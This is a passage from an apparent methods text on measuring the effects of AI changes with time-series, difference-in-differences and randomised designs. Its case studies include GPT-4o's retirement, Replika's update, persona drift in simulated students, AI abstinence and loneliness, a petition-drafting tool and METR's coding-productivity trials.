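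The two *p*-values differ because the regression's margins of error allow for similarity between neighbouring weeks but not for a baseline trend that isn't a straight line. Watanabe and Nakayashiki call the effect suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right. They got factors between 1.83 and 2.27 from several other versions of the analysis, including one that counted only visits in which people engaged with the page. These results don't strengthen the claim, because all the versions measure the same rise in January and none shows how often such rises happen by themselves.

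A *p*-value of 0.16 also doesn't show that the changes failed, because with a baseline this short and uneven, the test could easily miss a real effect. A baseline of 26 weeks has at most 25 places for a fake break, so even if the real jump were larger than every fake one, the *p*-value could not be much below 0.04. The fake dates also share most of their data with one another.

Glasp has a commercial interest in reporting a large gain, and the authors withhold the actual visit counts, although they publish indexed figures and their code. They do, however, report a test that weakens their result. They also list problems that no choice of date would solve. Glasp introduced its changes together over December and January, and some of the gain may come from new pages rather than better ones. For a future round, they suggest leaving a random selection of pages unchanged, which would give a cleaner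 comparison.

### GPT-5 in a forum about AI companions

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the new default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to. Researchers can treat the release as an interruption, although OpenAI did not plan it as an experiment on its users. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does so with 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments collected from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum whose members discuss their romantic relationships with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. The study measures how people wrote, not how the assistant behaved.

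They scored the writing with a word list that rates each word for valence (how pleasant it is) and dominance (how much it suggests being in control), among other things. They averaged the scores for each day and fitted a segmented regression with a break at the release.

Before the release, valence was rising by 0.00017 a day. Afterwards it fell by 0.00033 a day. The change of slope, *b*₃, is therefore −0.0005, which after 100 days would leave valence 0.05 below the pre-release trend on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominance also turned from a slight rise to a slight fall. The immediate jump was small for both. The topics changed more abruptly, with far fewer posts sharing pictures and creative prompts and far more reacting to changes in the model.

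A gradual decline in the months after a release is harder to attribute to the release than a sudden jump on the day, because anything else that happened in those months can also change the trend. Wu (2026) records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in late September OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation. Lee and colleagues found that threads about this rerouting were the most negative, at 1.12 standard deviations below other topics in valence, while threads about how model changes affected companions' replies were only 0.31 below. Part of the decline modelled as starting on 7 August may therefore have begun with the rerouting.

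The sampling could also have produced a slope. Reddit's interface returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so Lee and colleagues took posts from the forum's "Top" list, which ranks them by score, and its "New" list, which shows the latest. They then added other posts by the same users. Because they collected their data between October and December, posts from the "New" list would come mostly from the end of the period, while earlier months would depend more on popular posts. If popular posts are more cheerful than everyday ones, the average would fall towards the end even if the forum's mood had not changed.

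Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the jump in talk about model changes does not establish a cause, but then describe the other changes as likely effects of the update. The time series alone cannot support that conclusion. The interviews provide better evidence that the update mattered, since nine of the 13 people interviewed said model changes had significantly affected their relationships. Some survey respondents preferred GPT-5, and one called their companion more emotionally intelligent and no longer mindlessly sycophantic.

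Even with a perfect series, no regression could separate the effect of gaining a new model from the effect of losing an old one, because both happened on the same day. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 social media posts about the change, found complaints about both. Some people found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable, while others objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model.

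### Replika without erotic role play

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning them. Chatbots that had flirted with users now suggested changing the subject. On 24 March the company let only users who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

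For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) gathered 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Language models classified the mood of the posts.

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
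| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. De Freitas and colleagues compared averages from before and after the update instead of fitting a segmented regression, so they did not estimate a baseline trend or a change in slope, although their 33 days of baseline data would have let them do both. Because the change was so sudden, this matters less here than it would for the slow decline on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The negative share also stayed above its earlier level on almost every day for the rest of the month.

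Two further comparisons partly serve the purpose of fake dates. Around 3 February 2022, when there was no such update, the negative share fell by one percentage point, compared with a rise of 11 points in 2023 (both are averages of daily shares). A regular February slump is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Around another Replika update, in June 2023, the negative share fell by four points, so users do not complain more after every change. There are only two comparison dates, but the changes around them differ greatly from the 11-point rise.

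The people who post after an update may not be the same people who posted before it. The forums gained about 281 posts a day, about 118 of them negative. Newcomers could have produced the whole increase if 42% of their posts were negative, even while the regular posters kept writing exactly as before. The figures show that the forums became angrier and sadder, but not that the average Replika user did, or even that any one person's mood got worse.

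The content of the posts helps connect the change with the update. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness, and 60 blamed changes in the writer's Replika. Posts labelled as joyful also became more common, but many were ironic or nostalgic, so a researcher who relied on the labels alone could have mistaken them for expressions of real joy.

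De Freitas and colleagues state that this part of their work is correlational and that people who post in such forums may be unusually loyal users. They therefore added an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn at about 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the imagined company also offered a return to the old version, expected mourning after the cold update fell to 39. The experiment supports a causal link, although participants only imagined the loss.

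The Reddit data stop before the restoration in March. Data showing a recovery after 24 March would have strengthened the case that the removal caused the distress. Researchers sometimes plan to withdraw an intervention for the same reason.

De Freitas has since led a larger study of 54,861 posts, comparing the 30 days before and after the updates to Replika and ChatGPT. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Replika's post-update figure matches the first study's, but its baseline is only about half as high, presumably because the researchers chose or classified the posts differently. The estimated rise is therefore 25 points instead of 13, which shows how much an effect can depend on how researchers measure the baseline. De Freitas also cautions that words such as "depressed" in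 a post are not a clinical assessment.

### Changes that people know are coming

Replika's users did not know that their chatbots would change, so the date of the interruption is clear. Announcing a change in advance makes the date less clear because people can react before the assistant changes, which researchers call anticipation.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company had already removed the model in August 2025 and brought it back for paying users after protests. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described users pleading with OpenAI's chief executive and trying to recreate the model on their own computers. A study that used early February as its baseline would have measured people who were already reacting to the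 announcement.

Posts with the hashtag #keep4o show the same pattern. Wu collected 61,846 of them from 6,270 accounts, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting rose quickly after the announcement, peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined. But the hashtag measures protest and took hold because of the dispute, so it cannot show how people behaved while they took GPT-4o for granted.

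Suppose a forum contains 20 distressed posts a day before the announcement on 29 January, 26 a day between the announcement and the retirement on 13 February, and 30 a day afterwards. A researcher who uses the two weeks before the retirement as a baseline will find an increase of 4 posts a day. One who uses the period before the announcement will find an increase of 10 by the end. If the number had climbed steadily between the announcement and the retirement, segmented regression would extend the climb past the retirement, which could then appear to have reduced distress.

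Stockton and colleagues point out that researchers can always protect the baseline by moving the intervention's start date back to the day the change was first proposed or adopted. The estimate then covers the announcement and the retirement together, which is often what matters for users. For measures of the assistant itself, 13 February remains the right date because an announcement does not change the model.

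Researchers can also use a fake date to test for anticipation. Stockton and colleagues suggest choosing a date before the real start and estimating the effect between the two. For GPT-4o, a researcher could end the baseline on 28 January, project it forward and look for a gap before 13 February. A clear gap would mean that people had reacted early. The researcher could then model a separate jump and change of slope at the announcement and at the retirement, although the 15 days between them would leave little data for estimating the first slope.

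A longer baseline includes more events that may disturb it. A baseline for the retirement that starts in August 2025 contains the first removal of GPT-4o, its return and the rerouting of sensitive conversations. Stockton and colleagues call such earlier events nuisance interruptions. In their study of how a 2021 Texas abortion law affected the number of recorded pregnancies, the pandemic had already disturbed the baseline. They specified 14 possible shapes for the pandemic's effect, from none at all to a temporary peak, and combined the resulting models according to how well each predicted later parts of the baseline. This approach works only for events that come before the intervention.

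Different users also lost GPT-4o on different days. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on its business, enterprise and education plans can use it within custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. OpenAI also reports that only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. If the retirement had made each of them 10 points lonelier on some scale, the average across all users would have risen by 0.01 points. A researcher has to know who used the model, and until when, to have any chance of seeing an effect.

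Advance notice does not always lead people to act early, however. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes developers made to move applications away from AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, even though developers' software stops working if they wait too long. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, but only about 13% for OpenAI's assistant-building service, the Assistants API, which closed after a year's notice.

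Longer notice probably helps, but the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite their code rather than just change a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead. For one OpenAI model, 97% of the changes still came late despite 183 days' notice.

What an interrupted time series would find depends on when developers leave a model. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, developers made 25 times as many changes away from it as in a typical week over the previous two months. A break at the shutdown date would capture that reaction well. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers moved away from it at a nearly constant 23 to 29 changes a week from February to July, so a segmented regression would find hardly any jump at either date.

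## Comparing with a group the intervention does not reach

A projection from past behaviour leaves out anything new that happens after the intervention date. If a supplier updates the LLM judge in the same week that a company changes its prompt, the projected line stays where it was, and the prompt gets the credit for both changes. A comparison group, which researchers measure over the same period without giving it the intervention, goes through the same update. Its change is therefore an estimate of what would have happened to the treated group anyway. This is the difference-in-differences method:

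effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the company with the sycophantic assistant gives its new prompt to website users but keeps the old prompt in its phone app. The rate of agreement with false claims falls from 30% to 20% on the website and from 22% to 18% in the app. The estimated effect is −10 − (−4) = −6 points. This is the difference between the website's actual rate of 20% and a counterfactual of 26%, which is its 30% baseline minus the app's four-point fall.

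The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if the website's rate would have fallen by the same four points had nobody changed the prompt. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The comparison removes the effect of a judge update that lowers both rates equally, but not the effect of exams that bring students to the website and not to the app. If the company kept several weeks of baseline data, it can check whether the two rates rose and fell together before the prompt changed. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though the rates could still have diverged later for some other reason.

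The answer also depends on whether the company measures change in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting level. The app's fall of four points is 18% of its starting level. If the website's rate would also have fallen by 18% without the prompt, it would have reached 24.5%, and the prompt's effect would be −4.5 points instead of −6. Watanabe and Nakayashiki's ratio of visits was a proportional comparison. When two groups start far apart, a researcher has to choose between the two measures, and the data may not show which is right.

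### What random assignment adds

The company could instead choose at random which users get the new prompt. The two groups would then differ only by chance, both in their starting rates and in how those rates would have changed without the new prompt. Parallel trends would therefore hold on average, without the company having to argue for it. With large enough groups, the company could skip the baseline and compare the two rates afterwards.

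A baseline is still worth collecting. Chance usually leaves a small difference between the groups at the start, which researchers can subtract if they have measured it. People who are lonely in May also tend to be lonely in June, so adjusting for each person's earlier score removes much of the variation unrelated to the intervention and makes the estimate more precise. Baseline records also help researchers find out whether the effect differs between new and long-standing users, and what the people who later drop out were like. Dropout matters because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. If more people leave one group than the other, the remaining members may no longer be alike.

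### Simulated students who lose their character

Some researchers test teaching software on language models that play students. The test is useful only if the model stays in its role, but these models drift much as coding agents do. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of keeping a model in character against a control condition that used none of them.

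In each conversation, one model played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and told a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, with a checkpoint after every four. At each of the seven checkpoints, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, so the total could range from 0 to 54. The judges did not see the instructions that described the student.

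The experiment consisted of 1,200 conversations, 25 for each combination of six conditions, four models and two symptom strengths. In one condition, the student model received its full description again after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints. In another, it received a two-sentence reminder at the same points. Two more conditions used the same texts, but only when the score had moved far enough from its value at the first checkpoint. In the fifth, a separate model wrote a new instruction about the symptoms that had changed. In the sixth, the control, the student model received no added text. Each conversation started afresh, and nothing about it could influence which condition it was assigned to, so the arrangement works like random assignment.

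| Condition | First score | Last score | Change | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (control) | 27.5 | 7.6 | −19.9 | – |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −13.1 | +6.8 |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −16.0 | +3.9 |
| Full description, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | −13.3 | +6.6 |
| Short reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | −16.0 | +3.9 |
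| Tailored instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | −7.7 | +12.2 |

Someone who had only the second row would conclude that repeating the description fails. The student's symptoms fell by half despite three repetitions. But without any repetition they fell by almost three quarters, so the repetitions saved about 6.8 points:

(13.2 − 26.3) − (7.6 − 27.5) = −13.1 + 19.9 = 6.8

The last scores differ by 5.6 points. The other 1.2 points come from the baseline, because the conversations with repetitions happened to start a little lower.

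Leins and colleagues also compared how fast scores fell after the second checkpoint, the earliest point at which an intervention could have had an effect. The control lost 2.39 points per checkpoint and the group with scheduled repetitions lost 1.56, which is 35% less. This is a better summary than the 6.8 points, because the last measurement came at a favourable moment. Between checkpoints, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points when the model had just received its description again and fell by 5.19 when it had not (though the second figure includes the steep decline at the start). The group was reliably ahead of the control only at the third, fifth and seventh checkpoints, each of which followed a repetition. If the conversations had ended one checkpoint earlier, the estimated benefit would probably have been much smaller. In separate conversations, the researchers repeated the description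 after every checkpoint from the second to the sixth, and the score at the sixth was 4.59 points higher than under the original schedule.

None of the six conditions is a placebo. The control conversations contained no inserted message, so they cannot show whether an irrelevant message would have had some effect, as one did in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions.

### Why the control's whole course was needed

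The first two checkpoints came before any intervention, so a researcher without a control group might have tried to project them forward. The control lost 19.9 points in total and about 2.39 at each of the last five steps, which leaves a fall of about 8 points between the first checkpoint and the second. A straight line with that slope looks like this:

| Checkpoint | Straight line through the first two | What the control scored |
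|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 19.5 | about 19.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | about 15 |
| 5 | −4.5 | about 12 |
| 7 | −20.5 | 7.6 |

(The middle values for the control come from its average rate of decline.) The line falls below zero, the lowest possible score, by the fifth checkpoint. Measured against the line, even the control would seem to have gained 28 points by the end of the conversation.

A curve that drops quickly and then flattens fits the control conversations far better than a straight line. But nobody could have chosen that curve from two baseline measurements, and taking more would have meant starting the interventions later, after most of the drift had happened. The control conversations made choosing a curve unnecessary because they showed the whole course of the drift.

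However, subtracting the control group's change does not remove errors that affect only the treated group. The tailored instructions slowed the decline by 87%, by far the best result, but the model that wrote them was given the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the judges then used to score the outcome. The instructions may therefore have improved the student's results on the questionnaire without making it a more convincing student.

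The tailored instructions also used each conversation's first score as their target, so if a model had already strayed from its role in the first four messages, the instructions would have preserved the mistake. Leins and colleagues point out that a model can keep a character stable without portraying it correctly.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

People who have never used an AI assistant are hard to find, and the results of asking them to start might not apply to people who have relied on one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took access away from existing users. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Most used ChatGPT mainly for tasks rather than for company.

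Everyone completed a baseline survey. The researchers then randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Both groups answered four more surveys over the next two weeks.

The control group abstained from AI for one day because people who know they are in the treated group may report what they think the researchers want to hear, and people given nothing to do may lose interest and leave. Both groups agreed to abstain, installed the extension and answered the same questions. The estimate is therefore the effect of fourteen days without AI compared with one day, rather than with no abstention.

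The analysis is a difference-in-differences in the form of a regression:

loneliness = *a* + *b*·*G* + *c*·*P* + *d*·*G*·*P* + error

*G* is 1 for the two-week group and 0 for the one-day group. *P* is 0 at the baseline and 1 during the intervention period. So *b* is the difference between the groups at the start, *c* is the change in the one-day group, and *d* is the extra change in the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted for characteristics such as age and allowed for lasting differences between individuals. They estimated *d* at −0.10 baseline standard deviations, with a *p*-value of 0.028. This is a small effect, a tenth of the typical spread in loneliness among participants at the start, and the *p*-value implies a plausible range from almost zero to about twice that size.

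Other measures make the result more believable. The two-week group reported more social support and met more people in person, and the difference in daily social contacts grew over the two weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being, but people would probably have reported better moods too if they had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

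The researchers also used the baseline survey to balance the groups by how heavily people used ChatGPT and how long they had had an account, and to test who benefited most. Loneliness fell further among people with older accounts, but daily minutes spent with AI made no detectable difference. Without a record from before the two weeks, the researchers could not have separated people's usual habits from those the experiment had changed.

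Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. However, only 233 of 306 people in the two-week group (76%) and 209 of 319 in the one-day group (66%) answered the follow-up survey. Payment may partly explain the two-week group's higher response rate, since people could earn $80 for abstaining for two weeks but only $5.71 for a single day.

By a rough calculation, about 34 more members of the one-day group would have taken part if it had answered at the same rate as the other group. To cancel the whole effect, those 34 would have had to be about 1.2 standard deviations less lonely than the members who did answer, after allowing for baseline scores, which is unlikely. But a gap of only about 0.2 standard deviations would raise the *p*-value from 0.016 to above 0.05, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than it looks.

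Response rates at the end of the two weeks were also unequal, at 86% and 74%. Zhao and colleagues repeated that analysis after giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave, and got similar estimates. Such weights can only correct for characteristics recorded before people left, which is another reason to ask many questions at baseline.

### When every group uses a chatbot

A randomised experiment can still lack a group that the intervention does not reach. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. None of the nine resulting groups was asked to go without ChatGPT.

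Across all nine groups, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks than at the start, and they spent less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot estimate what would have happened without one or show that chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both. They label the text version a control, but it serves as one only for measuring the effect of adding a voice.

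People with a voice chatbot ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, once the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, an average of 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who types for six minutes a day may be a keener user than someone who speaks for six minutes, so comparing people with equal times can bring back differences between the groups that random assignment removed. Adjusting for a baseline measurement does not carry this risk, because the measurement is taken before the intervention begins.

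The experiment also found that heavier users were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. But it did not assign people to be heavy users, and someone whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more often.

The study also took two of its baselines late. It first measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use after a week of conversations, so any change in the first week is missing, as in Guingrich and Graziano's study of Replika. Loneliness and socialising had baselines from the start of the study.

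In the five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Microsoft researchers and colleagues (Chandra, Hernandez et al., 2025) asked 89 people to discuss social and emotional matters with an assigned assistant for at least ten minutes a day. A comparison group of 60 people used the internet and AI as they normally would. The researchers balanced the two groups by gender, previous AI use and whether people reported a mental health condition. The table shows the changes from the first survey to the last.

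| Measure | Usual use | Active use | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to AI | +27.8% | +60.8% | +33.0 points (2.3 to 63.7) |
| Perceived empathy of AI | +8.9% | +34.7% | +25.8 points (10.8 to 40.8) |
| Helpfulness of AI | +7.2% | +14.9% | +7.7 points (−2.7 to 18.2) |
| Willingness to recommend AI | +21.8% | +18.6% | −3.3 points (−21.2 to 14.7) |
| Liking for other people's company | +2.2% | +5.4% | +3.2 points (−0.9 to 7.2) |

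Daily emotional conversations seem to have had no effect on people's willingness to recommend AI. The active group became much more willing, and the increase was highly significant, but people who carried on as usual became just as willing. Without that second group, one would have credited the conversations with the increase. Attachment also rose in the second group, by almost half as much as in the active group. Both groups may have warmed to AI that summer, or answering questions about AI every week may have changed how they thought about it.

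The last row shows how easy it is to slip back into a before-and-after comparison. The active group's liking for other people's company rose significantly and the other group's did not. Chandra and colleagues take this as support for the idea that emotional use of chatbots may improve social relationships. But a significant change in only one group does not mean that the groups differ significantly. The difference between them here is 3.2 points, and its confidence interval includes zero.

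Even the clear results need some caution, because the active group rated its assigned assistant while the usual-use group rated AI in general. A person can grow fond of a particular chatbot more easily than of "AI". Subtracting one group's change from the other's is valid only if both groups were given the same measure.

The active group also started with lower ratings of AI's helpfulness and of its own satisfaction with AI, so its ratings had more room to rise, and regression to the mean could explain part of the catching up. The changes are also percentages of the starting score, which makes the same rise look larger from a low start. On a five-point scale, moving from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase, but moving from 4 to 5 is only 25%.

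### Countries as comparison groups

Companies often launch a product in some countries before others, which gives researchers a comparison group, though not a randomly assigned one. In October 2023, the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Australian users got it in late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the eleven weeks in between to estimate how the tool affected petitions.

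With several countries and many weeks, the difference-in-differences formula becomes a regression:

*Y*(*c*, *t*) = *α*(*c*) + *λ*(*t*) + *β*·*T*(*c*, *t*) + error

*Y*(*c*, *t*) is the outcome in country *c* in week *t*, such as the median length of a petition. The term *α*(*c*) is the country's usual level, and *λ*(*t*) is whatever changed that week in all the countries. *T*(*c*, *t*) is 1 if the country had the tool that week and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the estimated effect.

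New Zealand and India also received the tool late, but they could not be used for comparison because their petitions had followed different trends. Corpus and colleagues fitted a straight line to each outcome over the 65 baseline weeks and found that Australia's slopes did not differ significantly from those of the other three countries. They also tested a false launch date of October 2022, a year before the real one, and found no significant effects, so the usual differences between spring and autumn probably do not explain the results.

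The tool added an estimated 54 words to the median petition, with a 95% confidence interval of 47 to 60. The median was 110 words before the tool and rose to 201 across all four countries by the end of 2023, an increase of 91. A simple before-and-after comparison would clearly have exaggerated the tool's effect, though the gap between 54 and 91 shows only roughly by how much, because the two figures average the petitions differently.

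Part of the remaining increase may also come from AI. Australians could write petitions with ChatGPT and paste them in. In the last week of the comparison, a classifier labelled 28% of Australian petitions as AI-written, compared with 68% in the countries with the tool, though some of those labels will be wrong. The estimate is therefore best read as the effect of building a drafting tool into the website when other AI tools are already available. The effect compared with having no AI could be larger.

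The longer petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise.

With a single comparison country, anything unusual that happens there affects the estimate. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, less than two weeks after the launch elsewhere. If the referendum had made Australian petitions longer or more popular, the tool's estimated effect would have been too low. The share of petitions on government topics did not shift relative to Australia, which makes this problem less likely. The researchers also compared each of the three countries with a synthetic control, a mix of Australia, New Zealand and India weighted to follow that country's baseline, and got similar results.

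The main analysis covers more than 360,000 petitions but only four countries, and only one of them lacked the tool, so the number of petitions overstates the evidence. More Australian petitions would make the estimate of the Australian average more precise, but they would not show how much countries' averages tend to diverge for reasons unrelated to the tool.

### A launch that had already begun

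Before the official launch, Change.org tested the tool on some users in the three countries from April to September 2023 while it experimented with the tool's instructions. Corpus and colleagues did not know which users had the tool or how many, so they left out all 26 weeks of the test and ended the baseline before it began.

Suppose the tool adds 60 words to a petition and a third of users had it during the test. In the last weeks before the launch, petitions would already average 20 words more than without the tool. A researcher who used those weeks as a baseline would find that the launch added only 40 words. Companies commonly test new features on a share of their users first, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so a baseline often needs to end before the announced launch date.

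Leaving out the test weeks means that the baseline ends half a year before the researchers began measuring the effect. The comparison is valid only if, without the tool, the countries would have stayed on parallel trends for all that time. Later data partly support this assumption, because the four countries moved together again once Australia had the tool too.

The researchers also looked at 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition, which rules out that the tool simply attracted different writers. Among people who gained access between their first and second petitions, the second was 39% longer. Among those who had the tool both times or neither time, it was only 6 or 7% longer. Comparison with these two groups confirms the effect on length.

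People who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions had 25% lower odds of receiving a comment on the second. Corpus and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that the tool is associated with worse outcomes. But the odds also fell by about 17% for people who never had the tool, and by 34% for people who had it for both petitions. Second petitions seem to do worse in general, and gaining access to the tool may have contributed little to the drop.

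The researchers could not use this method for the number of people writing petitions. That number had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries before the tool arrived, so subtracting Australia's change would have been meaningless. They instead forecast the number from its own past values and from the numbers in countries without the tool. The actual number was 354 below the forecast, with a 95% interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above. They conclude that participation did not change, but the interval is wide enough to also be consistent with a moderate rise or fall.

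## Changes in who and what is measured: selection, dropout and regression to the mean

The averages for Bing Copilot changed mainly because newcomers used it differently. An average can also change when users leave. Suppose 100 users rate their satisfaction with an assistant from 0 to 10. Half of them give it 8 and half give it 4, so the average is 6.0. Over the next month, 30 of the less satisfied users leave. The remaining 70 give the same ratings as before, but their average is 6.9. If the company had released an update that month, it could wrongly attribute the 0.9-point rise to the update.

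The company could compare the 70 remaining users' ratings with their earlier ones and correctly find no change, but it still would not know whether the update drove the other 30 away. A comparison group would not help either if the update drove more people out of the group that received it. In studies of work, the tasks can change as well as the people.

### Two trials of AI coding tools

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, met these problems when it tried to measure how AI affects programmers' working speed. For its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for an average of five years. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and a random draw decided for each task whether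 they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks and earned $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor (a code editor with built-in AI) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Each developer worked under both conditions, so a fast or slow developer affected both averages. Listing the tasks before the draw fixed what the researchers would measure. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both without more getting done, for instance by writing longer code.

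Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. METR regards this misjudgement as better established than the slowdown, because the interval nearly includes zero but is far from the developers' estimates. The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code very well.

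Few tasks went unfinished. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were slowed by a similar 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the work was too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these tasks and found no sign that random assignment had influenced the decision to drop them.

### A forecast as the baseline for each task

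A developer who has fixed a bug cannot fix it again for the first time, so a task has no earlier measurement to serve as its baseline. Becker and colleagues used a forecast instead. Before the draw, developers estimated how long each task would take without AI, and the researchers included this estimate in a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β*·*A* + *δ*·log *F* + error

*T* is the time the task took, *F* is the forecast without AI, and *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *δ* describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts. The percentage effect of AI is e^*β* − 1, so the 19% slowdown corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17.

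Before adjustment for the developers' forecasts, tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average. The developers had expected those tasks to take slightly longer even without AI, so random assignment had put some of the harder tasks in the AI group. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

For this purpose, the forecasts only have to separate long tasks from short ones, and they did this moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59 between forecast and actual times for tasks without AI. They don't have to be accurate. If developers underestimate every task by half, log *F* is too low by the same amount each time, which changes *α* but not *β*. Like any baseline, though, the forecasts must be made before tasks are randomly assigned, because developers who know that AI is off limits could forecast longer times.

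A forecast by itself is much less useful as a counterfactual. If a developer expects a task to take 60 minutes without AI and spends 80 minutes on it with AI, the extra 20 minutes could come from the AI or from optimism about how long work takes. Tasks done without AI show how large that optimism is.

### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Negative figures in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

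| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown in the first row to a speedup in the second. Six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second row, which may explain part of the change. Better tools, more practice with them and different tasks may also have contributed. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the change is about 2.3 standard errors, by a rough calculation that treats the trials as independent and the intervals as 95% intervals. The gap between the returning and the new developers is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

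METR (2026) considers the new estimates an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

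AI agents have made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finishes. If the agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, the developer could record the task as taking either ten minutes or an hour. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues checked reported times against screen recordings and got nearly the same slowdown from both, but recordings are less helpful when someone is doing several things at once.

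### Tasks held back and tasks abandoned

Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for ten of them and makes no difference to the other ten. All 20 take 40 hours without AI and 30 with it, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back from the study eight of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining 12 take 24 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of only 8%. Random assignment can't correct this because it includes only the tasks that the developer submitted. The 8% is correct for those tasks but understates how much AI helps the developer across all 20.

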